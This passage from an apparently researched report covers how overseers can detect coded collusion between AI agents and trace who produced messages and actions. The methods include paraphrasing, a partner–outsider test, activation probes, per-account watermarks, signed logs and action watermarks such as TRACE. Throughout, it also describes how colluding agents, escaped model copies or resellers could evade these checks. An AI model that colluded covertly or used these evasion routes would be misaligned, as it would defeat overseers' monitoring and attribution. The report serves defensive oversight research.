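| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary raised | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

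Mild rewording fully removed only one of the six codes. Aggressive rewording disrupted all four that depended on form but had little effect on the two that depended on meaning. It also introduced errors into 16% of the summaries, including one where it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742.

These results also weaken a check that Anthropic has used to look for coded reasoning in its own models. Anthropic trains one copy of a base model on a newer model's reasoning and another copy on a paraphrase of that reasoning. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have contained something useful that the paraphrase removed. Anwar and colleagues point out that equal performance does not rule out coded reasoning, because the code may have survived the paraphrase.

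### Rewriting also removes the provenance mark

An overseer who paraphrases messages to stop collusion also damages the evidence of who wrote them. The codes that rewording removes are in the choice of words, and so are ordinary watermarks.

The rewriter is also a language model, so it can add its own watermark. This watermark shows that a message went through the rewriter, so a message of reasonable length without it may have bypassed the filter. But the watermark identifies the rewriter, not the agent that composed the message. If each account had its own watermark key, rewriting would also remove the link to the sender's account.

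A log can resolve most of this conflict. If the overseer stores each message and its sender's identity before rewording it, the recipient gets the reworded version and investigators can still test the original. This works only where one operator controls the channel between the agents. When agents from different companies write to each other directly, nobody may be able to reword the messages or keep the log.

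### The partner–outsider test

Analyzing the messages alone cannot reveal a secure code, but the code has to affect what somebody does. In October 2026 Denamganaï published a test based on that effect. If a message contains a code, the intended partner should react to its exact wording, and an outsider who doesn't know the code should not.

The simulated market had three sellers and three buyers and lasted ten trading hours. Sellers valued each lot at 80 and buyers at 100, and each seller could send one message an hour, which the other sellers read at the start of the next. All the agents ran on DeepSeek v4-flash. The messages of one seller, A, came from a script of short remarks. In the basic script each remark had a version that began with S and another that began with L, with the same meaning. Denamganaï ran ten markets in each of five conditions:

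- Nobody colludes.
- A and another seller, B, share a bonus on their combined profit, and A's messages are neutral.
- They share the bonus, and A openly states what it intends to do with its price.
- They share the bonus and a code, in which S tells B to hold its price and L tells B to lower it.
- They have the code, and A also states an intention, which agrees with the letter in some hours and contradicts it in others.

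The test runs afterwards, on logged prompts:

1. The overseer retrieves the prompt that B received before setting a price, with A's message in it.
2. Another model rewords A's message without changing its meaning.
3. The overseer runs B's model five times on each version and sorts the replies into lowering the price, holding it, raising it or withdrawing the offer. Five more runs on the original measure how much the replies vary anyway.
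4. The overseer repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that gets B's role and the public history but not B's private instructions, memory or notes.
5. The score is the change in B's behaviour minus the change in the outsider's, after correcting both for ordinary variation.

The change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each action occurs. If B lowers its price in all five replies to the original message but in only one of five replies to the reworded message, holding it in the other four, the change is 0.8. For an outsider that behaves the same way both times, the change is 0.

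Denamganaï sampled 40 hours from each condition. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged whether there was collusion in the market, once from A's messages alone and once from every seller's messages.

| Condition | Score (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
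| Shared bonus, stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 (same markets as the next row) | 9 of 10 (same markets as the next row) |
| Code, stated intention contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | as above | as above |

Scores were 0.48 to 0.59 in the conditions with a code and −0.10 to −0.01 in those without one. The message monitor did not help. It answered "no" in all 50 markets when it was given only A's messages. When it was given everything, it flagged more of the honest markets than of the code-only markets, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about minimum prices. It never identified A and B as the pair.

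The score could also be near zero because the outsider ignored A altogether. Denamganaï checked this by swapping in messages with different meanings. When A stated its intention openly, the outsider's behaviour shifted with the meaning of the message but not with its wording. The effect was small (0.05, with an interval that barely excludes zero), so this control is weaker than the main result.

The test can't detect collusion that relies only on the shared bonus, or codes that depend on what a message means rather than how it is worded. Denamganaï lists further limits. The experiment used one market design and one model, and the sellers were given a ready-made code based on first letters, which rewording destroys. The colluders also didn't know about the test, and a pair that expected it might authenticate their messages so that B ignored any altered one.

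A more awkward limit is that the overseer needs B's full prompt to run the test, and in these markets the prompt explained the code in plain language. B's own notes also mentioned the code in every coded hour that Denamganaï sampled, so an investigator with the same logs could have found it by reading them. The test would be more valuable for a code that B had learned in training, but a fresh copy of B's model would also know that code and react to it, which would shrink the score. Denamganaï suggests using a different company's model as the outsider in such cases. Until someone tries that, the test is most clearly useful for showing that an agent acted on a code, which finding the instruction in a log doesn't establish.

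For this test, the overseer has to know who sent each message, which agents received it, what else was in the recipient's prompt, and what the recipient did next. A watermark can help confirm the sender, but nothing in a text records who read it. The overseer must also still be able to run the recipient's model, so the log should record the exact model version.

### What the hidden content is worth

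Anwar and colleagues had earlier proposed a related measure, the steganographic gap. It compares how much a message helps someone who may know the code, the Receiver, with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't, the Sentinel. An auditor picks a task with known answers and gives it to both, with and without the message. If $U$ is the score on the task, then

$$\text{gap} = \left(U_{\text{Rec}}^{\text{with}} - U_{\text{Rec}}^{\text{without}}\right) - \left(U_{\text{Sen}}^{\text{with}} - U_{\text{Sen}}^{\text{without}}\right)$$

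In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips using four code words in place of "heads" and "tails". The model's written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the accuracy of a model that knew two of the code words by 37 points, a gap of 15 points. For a model that knew none of them, the gap was about 48 points.

Cachin's warden needs to know what innocent messages look like, but nobody has a reliable sample of innocent reasoning from a language model. The gap can be measured without such a sample. It can also reveal codes carried in the meaning of the text, which paraphrasing and the partner–outsider test miss. In the loan experiment, the gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points.

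The auditor has to guess what the hidden message is about. If two agents are exchanging passwords and the auditor tests how well they predict prices, the gap will be close to zero. If the Sentinel is less capable than the Receiver, there will be a gap even without a code, and a Receiver that suspects a test can deliberately do badly. An instruction to act next month may have no measurable effect today. A positive gap also shows only that the Receiver can use the hidden content, whereas the partner–outsider test measures whether an agent uses it in its own work.

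### When nobody can see inside the other agents

Both tests require access to the suspect agent's model. Ghanem considers a harder case, in which several companies' agents meet on a shared platform and no company can inspect the others' models or prompts. In a procurement auction, for instance, supplier agents might use the phrasing or timing of their bids to agree on who wins each round, and each bid would look reasonable on its own.

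Ghanem's proposed detector looks for statistical links between what the agents do and who wins. One part shuffles the agents' identities to check whether the pattern depends on who sent what. Others examine word frequencies, message timing and the agents' use of tools. Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works, so the support for it is theoretical, and the theory is mostly about the limits of detection. If the platform sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, for example, any test can beat chance by at most half the margin that the full record would allow.

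Reliable identities are important because colluders can spread a hidden message over several sessions so that each one contains too little to detect. Ghanem suggests giving agents stable identifiers and combining each agent's session records before running the statistics. This lets weak evidence accumulate, just as pooling several texts from one source helps with a damaged watermark, but the identifier doesn't decode anything.

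### Reading the model's internal state

A company that runs the agents itself can also examine their activations, the numbers computed inside the model. It does this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committee meetings in which some members had secret instructions to collude, then applied the probes to a card game where players passed signals through ordinary-looking remarks.

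The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best method for each of four open-weight models reached 0.99 or more on the card game. Claude models that read only the transcripts couldn't tell colluding games from innocent ones without being shown examples. Given examples of the kind used to train the probes, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions.

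Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that a probe could score well in the earlier experiments just by recognising the instruction to collude, because every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. The published type of probe could not tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers as examples of innocent agents reached 1.00, but dropped to 0.61 once the instruction was no longer in the text the model was processing.

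Probes do seem to detect some information about the decision itself. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each one choose, a probe trained on those choices reached 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 45% of attempts to collude, too few to rely on but far more than the 5% caught by the best analysis of the agents' public positions. Probes also recognised agents whose goal of colluding came from training rather than an instruction (0.995). This is encouraging because the partner–outsider test is weakest when a code comes from training.

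To use a probe's result, the operator needs records showing which running copy produced the suspicious activations and which message it was writing at the time. An outside investigator who finds the message later can't reconstruct this from the text.

### Can models recognise their own writing?

Copies of one model that work for different customers might recognise each other by their writing style, and so find potential partners for collusion without exchanging any signal that an overseer could notice.

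The evidence that models can recognise their own writing when asked is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three earlier studies: Panickssery and colleagues found some ability, which further training made very strong; Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability; and Laine and colleagues found the ability in only some models. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written a given text. If one text in ten were its own, a model could score 90% by always answering "no", and most scored below that. The models also did little better than chance at naming which of the ten had written a text.

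A model's activations may carry information about who wrote a text that its answers don't show. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used 8,192 news articles and found that a simple classifier could separate a model's own summaries from human ones using the model's activations, even when the summaries were very short. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) concludes that models given the usual assistant training recognise their own output and react to it. However, colluders in a market full of AI agents would need to tell their own text from that of other AIs, which is harder than telling it from a human's.

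An agent that recognized a copy of itself would still not know whom the copy was working for, what instructions it had, or whether it would cooperate or report the approach. Their shared training might help the two agree on a code, as in the tests by Motwani and colleagues, but another customer's honest agent would write in the same style.

A good watermark shouldn't make recognition easier, because its pattern looks random without the key. A cruder mark, such as a fixed list of favoured words, is less safe. The forgery and distillation experiments showed that models can learn such a list from samples, so a model might also come to recognise it. With a public detector, an agent wouldn't need to learn the pattern. If it had internet access, it could submit a competitor's messages to find out whether they came from its own developer's model, which is a reason to limit how often anonymous users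 can query the detector.

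## Tracing text and actions through chains of agents, accounts and resellers

A message from an AI agent may pass through several agents and accounts before it reaches the person it harms. One agent might plan the message and have another company's model write it, and a third agent might send it from a reseller's account. Investigators need evidence of how the message moved between them, as well as which model wrote it.

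In *Watermarking considered overrated?*, a forum post from 2023, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued that people usually want to know whether the supposed author of a text endorses it, and that a digital signature can establish this. Filan also thought that relying on watermarks can hinder safety research. Anyone with access to a model's weights or token probabilities can get around the mark, so the developer has to withhold that access from researchers who could use it. Filan wondered whether a mark inside the weights would solve the problem. The weight watermarks described earlier partly solve it, although further training erodes them.

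Signatures work well when the sender wants to be recognized, as a bank does when it writes to customers. An agent coordinating in secret has no reason to sign anything, and a missing signature is hardly suspicious because most ordinary text is unsigned. According to a reply to the post, a signature can track where content came from but not the tools that made it.

### Linking accounts through their inputs

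Another reply suggested using watermarks for something signatures can't do. Whether a request is dangerous often depends on the project it belongs to. Searching a program for security flaws could be a step towards fixing them or towards building a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). A provider might be able to tell which by looking at everything done under one API key, the credential that identifies a customer's account, but some users would then split their work across several keys. The commenter was thinking of a more capable ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that ran a commercial model in a loop with destructive goals.

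If the provider watermarks its outputs, it can also look for the watermark in the prompts it receives. The post only sketches the idea, but a working version might look like this:

1. The provider tests each incoming prompt for its own watermark.
2. It ignores marked passages that the same account generated earlier, because each new prompt in a conversation normally includes the model's previous replies.
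3. It finds out which account generated any other marked passage.
4. It counts the links between each pair of accounts and reviews the pairs that repeatedly feed each other.

A single link is weak evidence, since people often paste AI-written reports into their own chatbots. A loop in which two accounts exchange hundreds of passages within seconds is much more unusual.

Separate watermark keys for each account would make the third step possible, but the number of tests grows quickly. A provider that checks 10 million prompts a day against a million keys runs 10 trillion tests. To expect at most one false match a day, it needs a threshold of about $z = 7.35$. A 200-token text, watermarked with half the vocabulary on the green list, would need 152 green tokens to reach that threshold. Marked texts average nearly 160, so the test would catch most unedited copies, but light editing could bring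 a copy below the threshold.

A provider could use less computation by testing for one key shared by the whole service and then searching stored outputs for the source of each marked passage. A search can find word-for-word copies without a watermark, but the watermark helps when someone has edited the copy slightly or when the provider has deleted the original to protect its customers' privacy.

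The commenter conceded that the link breaks if a weaker AI summarises the first account's output, because the summary can keep the meaning without the mark. If the first account's provider also runs the weaker AI, the summary carries that provider's mark, and the original passage appears in the summariser's prompt. A model on the user's own computer leaves neither trace. This can happen without anyone intending to hide anything, since an agent's harness might use a cheap local model to shorten its notes.

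Accounts with different providers are also hard to link. If part of a system runs on Claude and part on GPT, Anthropic may receive text with OpenAI's watermark but lack the key to test for it. The two companies would have to share detectors or compare records.

### What a signed request proves

Agents can sign their actions even if the text they produce is unsigned. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how this could work for visits to websites. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's standards. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address, and every request from the agent includes that address and a signature. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. It can then recognise the same visitor next time and decide whether to admit it.

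A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

The signature may not cover the message. In its simplest form, it covers only the website's name and the operator's address, so anyone who intercepts it can attach it to different content for the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. To tie a signature to the words of a post, the operator has to include a digest (a short code computed from the content) and sign that too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content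 to protect. An investigator should therefore check what a signature covers before using it as evidence of who posted something.

### Identifiers and delegation

An operator may run thousands of agents, and its signature doesn't distinguish between them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a persistent identifier for every running agent, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. According to a survey cited in *AI Identity*, however, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use credentials that belong to people. If ten agents share a key, the provider's records may show only that one of them acted.

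The most mature system that *AI Identity* reviews is SPIFFE, which issues short-lived certificates to running programs. It first checks details such as the program's software image and the system account it runs under, so a rogue process on the same machine can't get another program's certificate just by requesting it. The certificate identifies the connecting program, but not the weights inside it or the instructions it has received. The signed "agent cards" in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, provide weaker evidence because operators write them and no third party confirms which model is behind them.

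The gaps widen when agents delegate work. Suppose a person gives agent A a task, A passes part of it to B, and B passes part of that to C. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service in the chain trace the request back to the person. *AIP* (2026) reports that neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, verifies A's authority, limits what B may do or records the delegation.

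*AIP* proposes a token that is passed along with the job. Each agent that delegates adds a signed section, which can narrow the permissions but never widen them, and a further section records the completed work. A service at the end of the chain can check the whole sequence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that such chains also make legal responsibility easier to assign, because a court could follow the keys back to a human principal without deciding whether the same agent had persisted throughout.

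Colluding agents won't volunteer to carry tokens that identify them, but a service can refuse any action that arrives without a valid token. A covert agent must then leave a record, steal someone else's token or use a service that doesn't require one. Payment systems already use similar checks. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction so that an agent can't reuse it to buy something else.

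### Signed logs

Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the record of an agent's actions. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry, and the organisation signs the result. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. Deleting an entry from the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

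This protects the log from anyone who lacks the signing key. The organisation that keeps the log has the key, so it could alter an entry and rebuild the chain from that point. It could also drop the most recent entries, because no later entry refers to them. Regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider would reveal either change, since the rebuilt or shortened log would no longer match the outsider's copy.

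The log entries described in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* include the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. If the tool sends email, someone who already has the email can confirm that it matches the entry, though changing even one comma breaks the match. Nobody can recover the email from the hash. The receiving organisation logs only the actions it allows, so its log would omit a series of refused requests, which could be an early sign of misconduct.

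### Official proposals

Governments have begun to ask for this kind of infrastructure, but so far they have concentrated on cooperative agents. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues described a possible project for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to connect each action to a human's authorisation. The first phase would cover agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, such as an escaped copy of a model.

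The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed the paper in October with a blog post of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The government has similar problems with its own agents. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

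*AI Identity* notes that China requires metadata attributing AI-generated content to the system that produced it, while the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on such content. Neither rule would reveal which agent asked for the content. Guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency comes closer. It calls for a registry of trusted agents and bars agents from passing privileges to each other without explicit authorisation.

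### Finding where one agent's text ends and another's begins

When someone pastes a finished report into an email, its identifiers and logs are not copied with it. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to recover the sequence of authors from the text alone. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, gives each agent in a group its own watermark key, and a trusted auditor keeps a registry of all the keys.

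As an agent writes, its sampler slightly raises or lowers the score of each possible token in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding token. The auditor later works through the text as follows:

1. For every token, the auditor calculates how well it fits each agent's pattern.
2. The auditor averages these scores over a window of 64 tokens, which moves along the text 16 tokens at a time.
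3. At each position, the auditor subtracts the second-best agent's score from the best agent's score to find the lead.
4. The auditor keeps a running total of how far the lead departs from its average, and marks a change of author where that total departs far enough from zero.
5. The auditor assigns each segment to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

Suppose tokens score 0.4 on average under their author's key and 0 under any other. In a window that contains only A's words, A leads B by 0.4. If 48 of the 64 tokens are A's and 16 are B's, A scores 0.3 and B 0.1, so the lead is 0.2. When the window is half A's and half B's, the scores are equal. As the window moves further into B's text, B leads by a growing margin.

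Nian and colleagues tested groups of four to six agents, all running on a small Llama model, that passed messages in a chain, a tree or a star. Their method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.1, which had no watermark to work from, assigned less than 33% correctly. An ordinary green-list watermark with a separate key for each agent reached between 78.6% and 82.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving each agent a key, and the new design added a few points. The new design was also much better than the green list at recovering which agent followed which.

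Accuracy was highest with a 64-token window and fell with narrower or wider ones. A short contribution, such as a ten-word reply, would fill only a small part of that window and could easily go unnoticed in the surrounding text.

Light rewriting lowered accuracy less than the translation results for ordinary watermarks might suggest. Translating the text into French and back lowered it by at most 2.4 percentage points, and going through Chinese lowered it by about 5.5. But in this test the auditor already knew where each segment began and only had to choose among four known agents, which takes much less evidence than deciding whether a text from the internet carries a watermark.

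Nian and colleagues also assume that the agents are honest and all carry the watermark, and they leave deliberate removal and forgery outside their scope. When they replaced a tenth of the segments with unmarked text in one test, accuracy fell by 5.6 points. The procedure assigns every segment to a registered agent, so it would attribute an outsider's words to whichever agent fit best. An auditor who suspected an outsider would need an extra test of whether a segment came from any registered agent.

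The assumption of honesty is less restrictive if it applies to the operators, because a misbehaving agent can't switch off a watermark that its operator's sampler adds. But the agent can still have another model write the message, or quote a long passage by a different agent so that the auditor attributes the segment to that agent.

### Why actions need marks of their own

*AgentMark* watermarks an agent's choice of actions rather than its words, because a harness discards most of the words around the actions. It prompts the agent for a probability for each available action, then uses a secret key to choose one in a way that preserves those probabilities. Together, the choices encode an identifier, such as an account number.

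On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, *AgentMark* embedded about half a bit of the identifier per step, or 5 bits per task. An identifier that can distinguish a million accounts needs 20 bits, plus about 8 more to keep false matches below 1%, so an investigator would need the logs of about six tasks. The code tolerates missing steps because each bit in the log depends on several bits of the identifier. It is weaker when only a reworded version of the log survives. When another model rephrased what the agent had observed, the test recovered only 17% of the embedded bits.

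### TRACE and the reseller who controls the log

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that licenses a developer's agent and sells it as its own, or as a better product than it is. The reseller stores every log because it bills customers for their use. If a customer is harmed and asks whose agent was responsible, the reseller holds the evidence and may want to hide the answer. Signing the logs doesn't help, because the reseller can remove the signature, as well as reword the log, before handing it over.

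The reseller can delete or rewrite records in the log, and a mark with a single key can't resist both. If the key depends on a step's position in the log, deleting one record shifts all the later steps, so their keys no longer match the mark. If the key depends on the log's content, rewriting that content also breaks the match. TRACE uses two marks, one to resist deletion and one to resist rewriting.

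**The selection mark** is in the agent's choice of action. It works like Aaronson's text watermark, but with a keyed number $r$ for each available action instead of each token. That number depends on the records of the previous decision but not on the step's position, so deleting a record disrupts the test only for the next decision.

The tally mark is the pattern of how many records follow each action. Normally one record follows, containing the result. At about half of the decisions, TRACE adds a second record that repeats information the agent already has. The key determines which decisions these are from the task's number and the decision's position, so rewording the records does not affect the mark. If the pattern for six decisions is 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, a marked log has exactly those counts, while an unmarked log with one record each time matches three of them. Over 30 decisions, an unrelated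 log has about a one in a billion chance of matching every count.

Gao and colleagues pooled about 120 ToolBench tasks for each test and counted a score above $z = 2$ as a detection. The table also includes *AgentMark* and a simple mark that makes "green" actions more likely.

| What the reseller does | Selection mark | Tally mark | AgentMark | Green actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.34 | 14.34 | 15.85 | 7.09 |
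| Deletes 70% of result records | 4.06 | Below 2 | 8.67 | 2.80 |
| Replaces the recorded actions | −3.51 | 14.34 | −4.04 | 0.29 |

In the last row, another model saw each action the agent had taken and replaced it in the log with a different plausible one. The selection score fell below zero because the replacements were actions that had lost to the original under the secret key, so they tended to have low values of $r$. More data would push the score further down. The tally mark didn't change, because Gao and colleagues define rewriting in a way that rules out adding or removing records. That definition doesn't cover a reseller who merges two records into one.

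The 70% figure also depends on Gao and colleagues' assumption that the reseller can delete the results of actions but not the actions themselves, because the developer's service carried them out. A reseller who could delete the actions as well would do more damage.

When the reseller both deleted and rewrote records, at least one mark usually remained detectable. Both marks failed when the reseller deleted 70% of the result records and rewrote at least 60% of the actions, or deleted 50% and rewrote 80%. Gao and colleagues argue that laundering the log this heavily would ruin the product, because the log would be useless to customers.

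That argument is weaker against a reseller who chooses what to delete. The extra records, about a third of the result records, are easy to recognise because they repeat earlier information and have no action of their own. Removing only these would cause customers no loss and leave one record after every action, so the tally would match about half the time, as in an unmarked log. The reseller would not have to delete 70% of the results, but would still have to falsify many recorded actions to defeat the selection mark.

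Gao and colleagues propose comparing the reseller's log with what the developer's service actually ran. This should expose the missing records, but a developer whose own record is that complete might not need a watermark to settle the dispute. TRACE is most useful when the developer's record is incomplete or an outside auditor doesn't trust it.

### The cost in entropy

Entropy limits marks on actions as it limits marks on text. An unmarked decision adds 1 to the expected selection score. Gao and colleagues prove that each marked decision adds at least $1 + H/2$, where $H$ is the decision's entropy in natural units.

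With two equally likely actions, the exact expected score is 1.5, a surplus of 0.5. The standard deviation for $n$ unmarked decisions is $\sqrt{n}$, so the average $z$ is $0.5n/\sqrt{n} = 0.5\sqrt{n}$. Reaching $z = 4$ takes 64 such decisions, or about 46 ToolBench tasks, since each task contains about 1.4 usable decisions. Agents with more tools to choose from need fewer decisions.

Longer tasks make detection much easier. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores with 23 to 25 decisions per task, the selection mark identified 87% to 94% of single logs at a 1% false positive rate, and the tally mark identified about 85%. On ToolBench, no mark was reliable on a single log, but the tally mark identified every group of ten logs.

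TRACE had no clear effect on the agent's success rate, whereas the green-action mark lowered it by 8.1 percentage points on one set of ALFWorld tasks. TRACE's main drawback is longer logs, with 11 or 12 extra records per ALFWorld task.

These tests don't include an agent that tries to avoid the mark. *AgentMark* and TRACE rely on the agent to give probabilities for its possible actions. An agent that always claimed to be certain of its next action would leave no entropy for the selection mark. The tally mark would remain unless the agent could edit its own log, which would put it in much the same position as the reseller.

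### Following one message

Suppose agent A, which runs on company 1's model, asks company 2's model to write a message. A passes the message to agent B, which runs on company 3's model, and B sends the message to a stranger. The table shows which parts of this chain each carrier could record.

| Carrier | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the message | Company 2's model wrote it; with a key for each account, A's account there | What A asked for, and B's role |
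| Account linking | A's text reaching B, but only if B also used company 2's model | Any handover between different providers |
| Signature on B's request | The holder of B's key sent the request; also the message, if the signature covers it | A, and the model that wrote the words |
| Identifier for each running agent | Which copies of A and B made each request | What passed between them, without a log |
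| Delegation token | A gave the job to B, if both used the protocol | Who wrote the words, and any unofficial handover |
| Signed logs | Each company's own part of the chain | How the parts connect, until someone compares the logs |
| Implicit Execution Tracing | Company 2's model wrote the words, if the registry has its key | A, whose words aren't in the message, and B |
| AgentMark or TRACE | A's choice to call the model and B's choice to send, each in its own log | Who wrote the words, and the link between A and B |

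The stranger has only the message and perhaps B's signature. Company 2 can test the message to confirm that its model wrote it, and may find in its log that A's account requested it. Company 3's log may record that the same text reached B shortly afterwards. An investigator with both logs can connect A to B by comparing the text and the times, which neither company could do alone.

A could break that comparison by rewording the message on its own machine before passing it on. The hashes would no longer match, and company 2's watermark would probably be too weak to detect. B's signature would still be valid, because B did send the message. The investigator would have to rely on the timing, the meaning of the text and whatever B's log recorded about its source.

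Company 1's log is the most useful record, because A's request, the reply and the handover to B all passed through A's model. An investigator who starts from the message may reach that log last, after obtaining records from companies 2 and 3. If A is an escaped copy on a private server, company 1 has no log of it. The investigator then depends on records from companies 2 and 3, which dealt with A as an ordinary customer or partner.

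## What a positive result tells an investigator

An investigator who has only a suspicious message can begin by asking AI companies whether it carries their watermark. Until recently, most companies had none. *Position* (2025), by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, identified only Google as having watermarked its chatbot's text. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also marking text, on quite different terms.

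### Which companies mark text, and who can check it

| Company | Which text carries a watermark | Who can test a text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 Claude models, worldwide, including through most cloud partners | Regulators, police, media, independent researchers and some others, in a private preview |
| Google | Output of the Gemini app and API | The public detector covers images, video and audio, but not text |
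| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, by default; API output anywhere, if the customer turns it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

It was hard to establish even whether Google watermarks text from the Gemini API. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone who seems to work at Google first told a developer that it didn't, then checked with colleagues and reported that it did. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, Google opened its detector to everyone in October, but not for text.

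All three companies use sampler watermarks, so text from an escaped copy would not be watermarked. When Anthropic writes that it applies its watermark "at the model level", it means that every Claude product has the watermark, not that the watermark is in the weights.

OpenAI's textGrain is the newest watermark. Li Xiang, first author of its technical report, explained it to 樊 (2026) with a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the two words remain equally likely over all keys. With any one key, the choice keeps 0.88 bits of its original 1 bit of entropy, whereas a plain Gumbel scheme would use all of it and give the same answer every time. textGrain limits how much entropy the mark may use.

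Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. It did much worse on texts about mathematics.

Anthropic had not published false positive or false negative rates for its detector by mid-August, according to The Next Web (2026). Without those rates, an investigator who gets a positive result can't work out how strong the evidence is.

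### What the law requires

The companies acted when they did because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the amendment left the article's other duties on their original timetable. The marking duty now covers both old and new systems, though nobody has to label content from before August.

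The details are in a voluntary code of practice (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories that provide AI systems.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final code, shows that little of the code concerns misconduct by AI systems. Signatories must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, so the one-line remarks in Denamganaï's simulated market would not need a watermark. Logging is optional, although a log is often more useful than a watermark for tracing an agent. The final version also softened the model-level marking requirements that might have encouraged weight watermarks.

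Under the code, providers must offer a detector, in principle free of charge, and give regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations unlimited use of it. By 2 February 2027 the detectors must also work together, for instance through a shared tool or a common interface that passes each query to the right company. An investigator could then check a message of unknown origin against all the signatories' marks at once, which would also help with messages between agents from different companies.

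Other jurisdictions require less for text. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, according to CEPA, a think tank. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text and require visible labels and identifying information in a file's metadata, but they only encourage watermarks.

All these rules bind companies that offer AI services. Nobody can enforce them against an escaped copy of a model, and a company can comply fully and still be unable to recognise such a copy.

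### Why companies held back

Before the law changed, a company that marked its text took a commercial risk for other people's benefit. Aaronson says this is partly why OpenAI didn't use his scheme. Search Engine Journal reports that a survey was behind the decision. Almost 30% of ChatGPT users in the survey said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a general problem. Users who dislike the mark can move to another provider or run an open-weight model themselves, so the first company to adopt it risks losing users. They doubted that regulation alone would lead to wide adoption. Anthropic and OpenAI acted quickly in 2026, which counts against that view, but their choices still reflect these incentives. OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU. Anthropic marks it worldwide because it lacks a durable way to limit the mark to one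 region, but it is still evaluating alternatives, and coverage outside Europe could shrink if it finds one.

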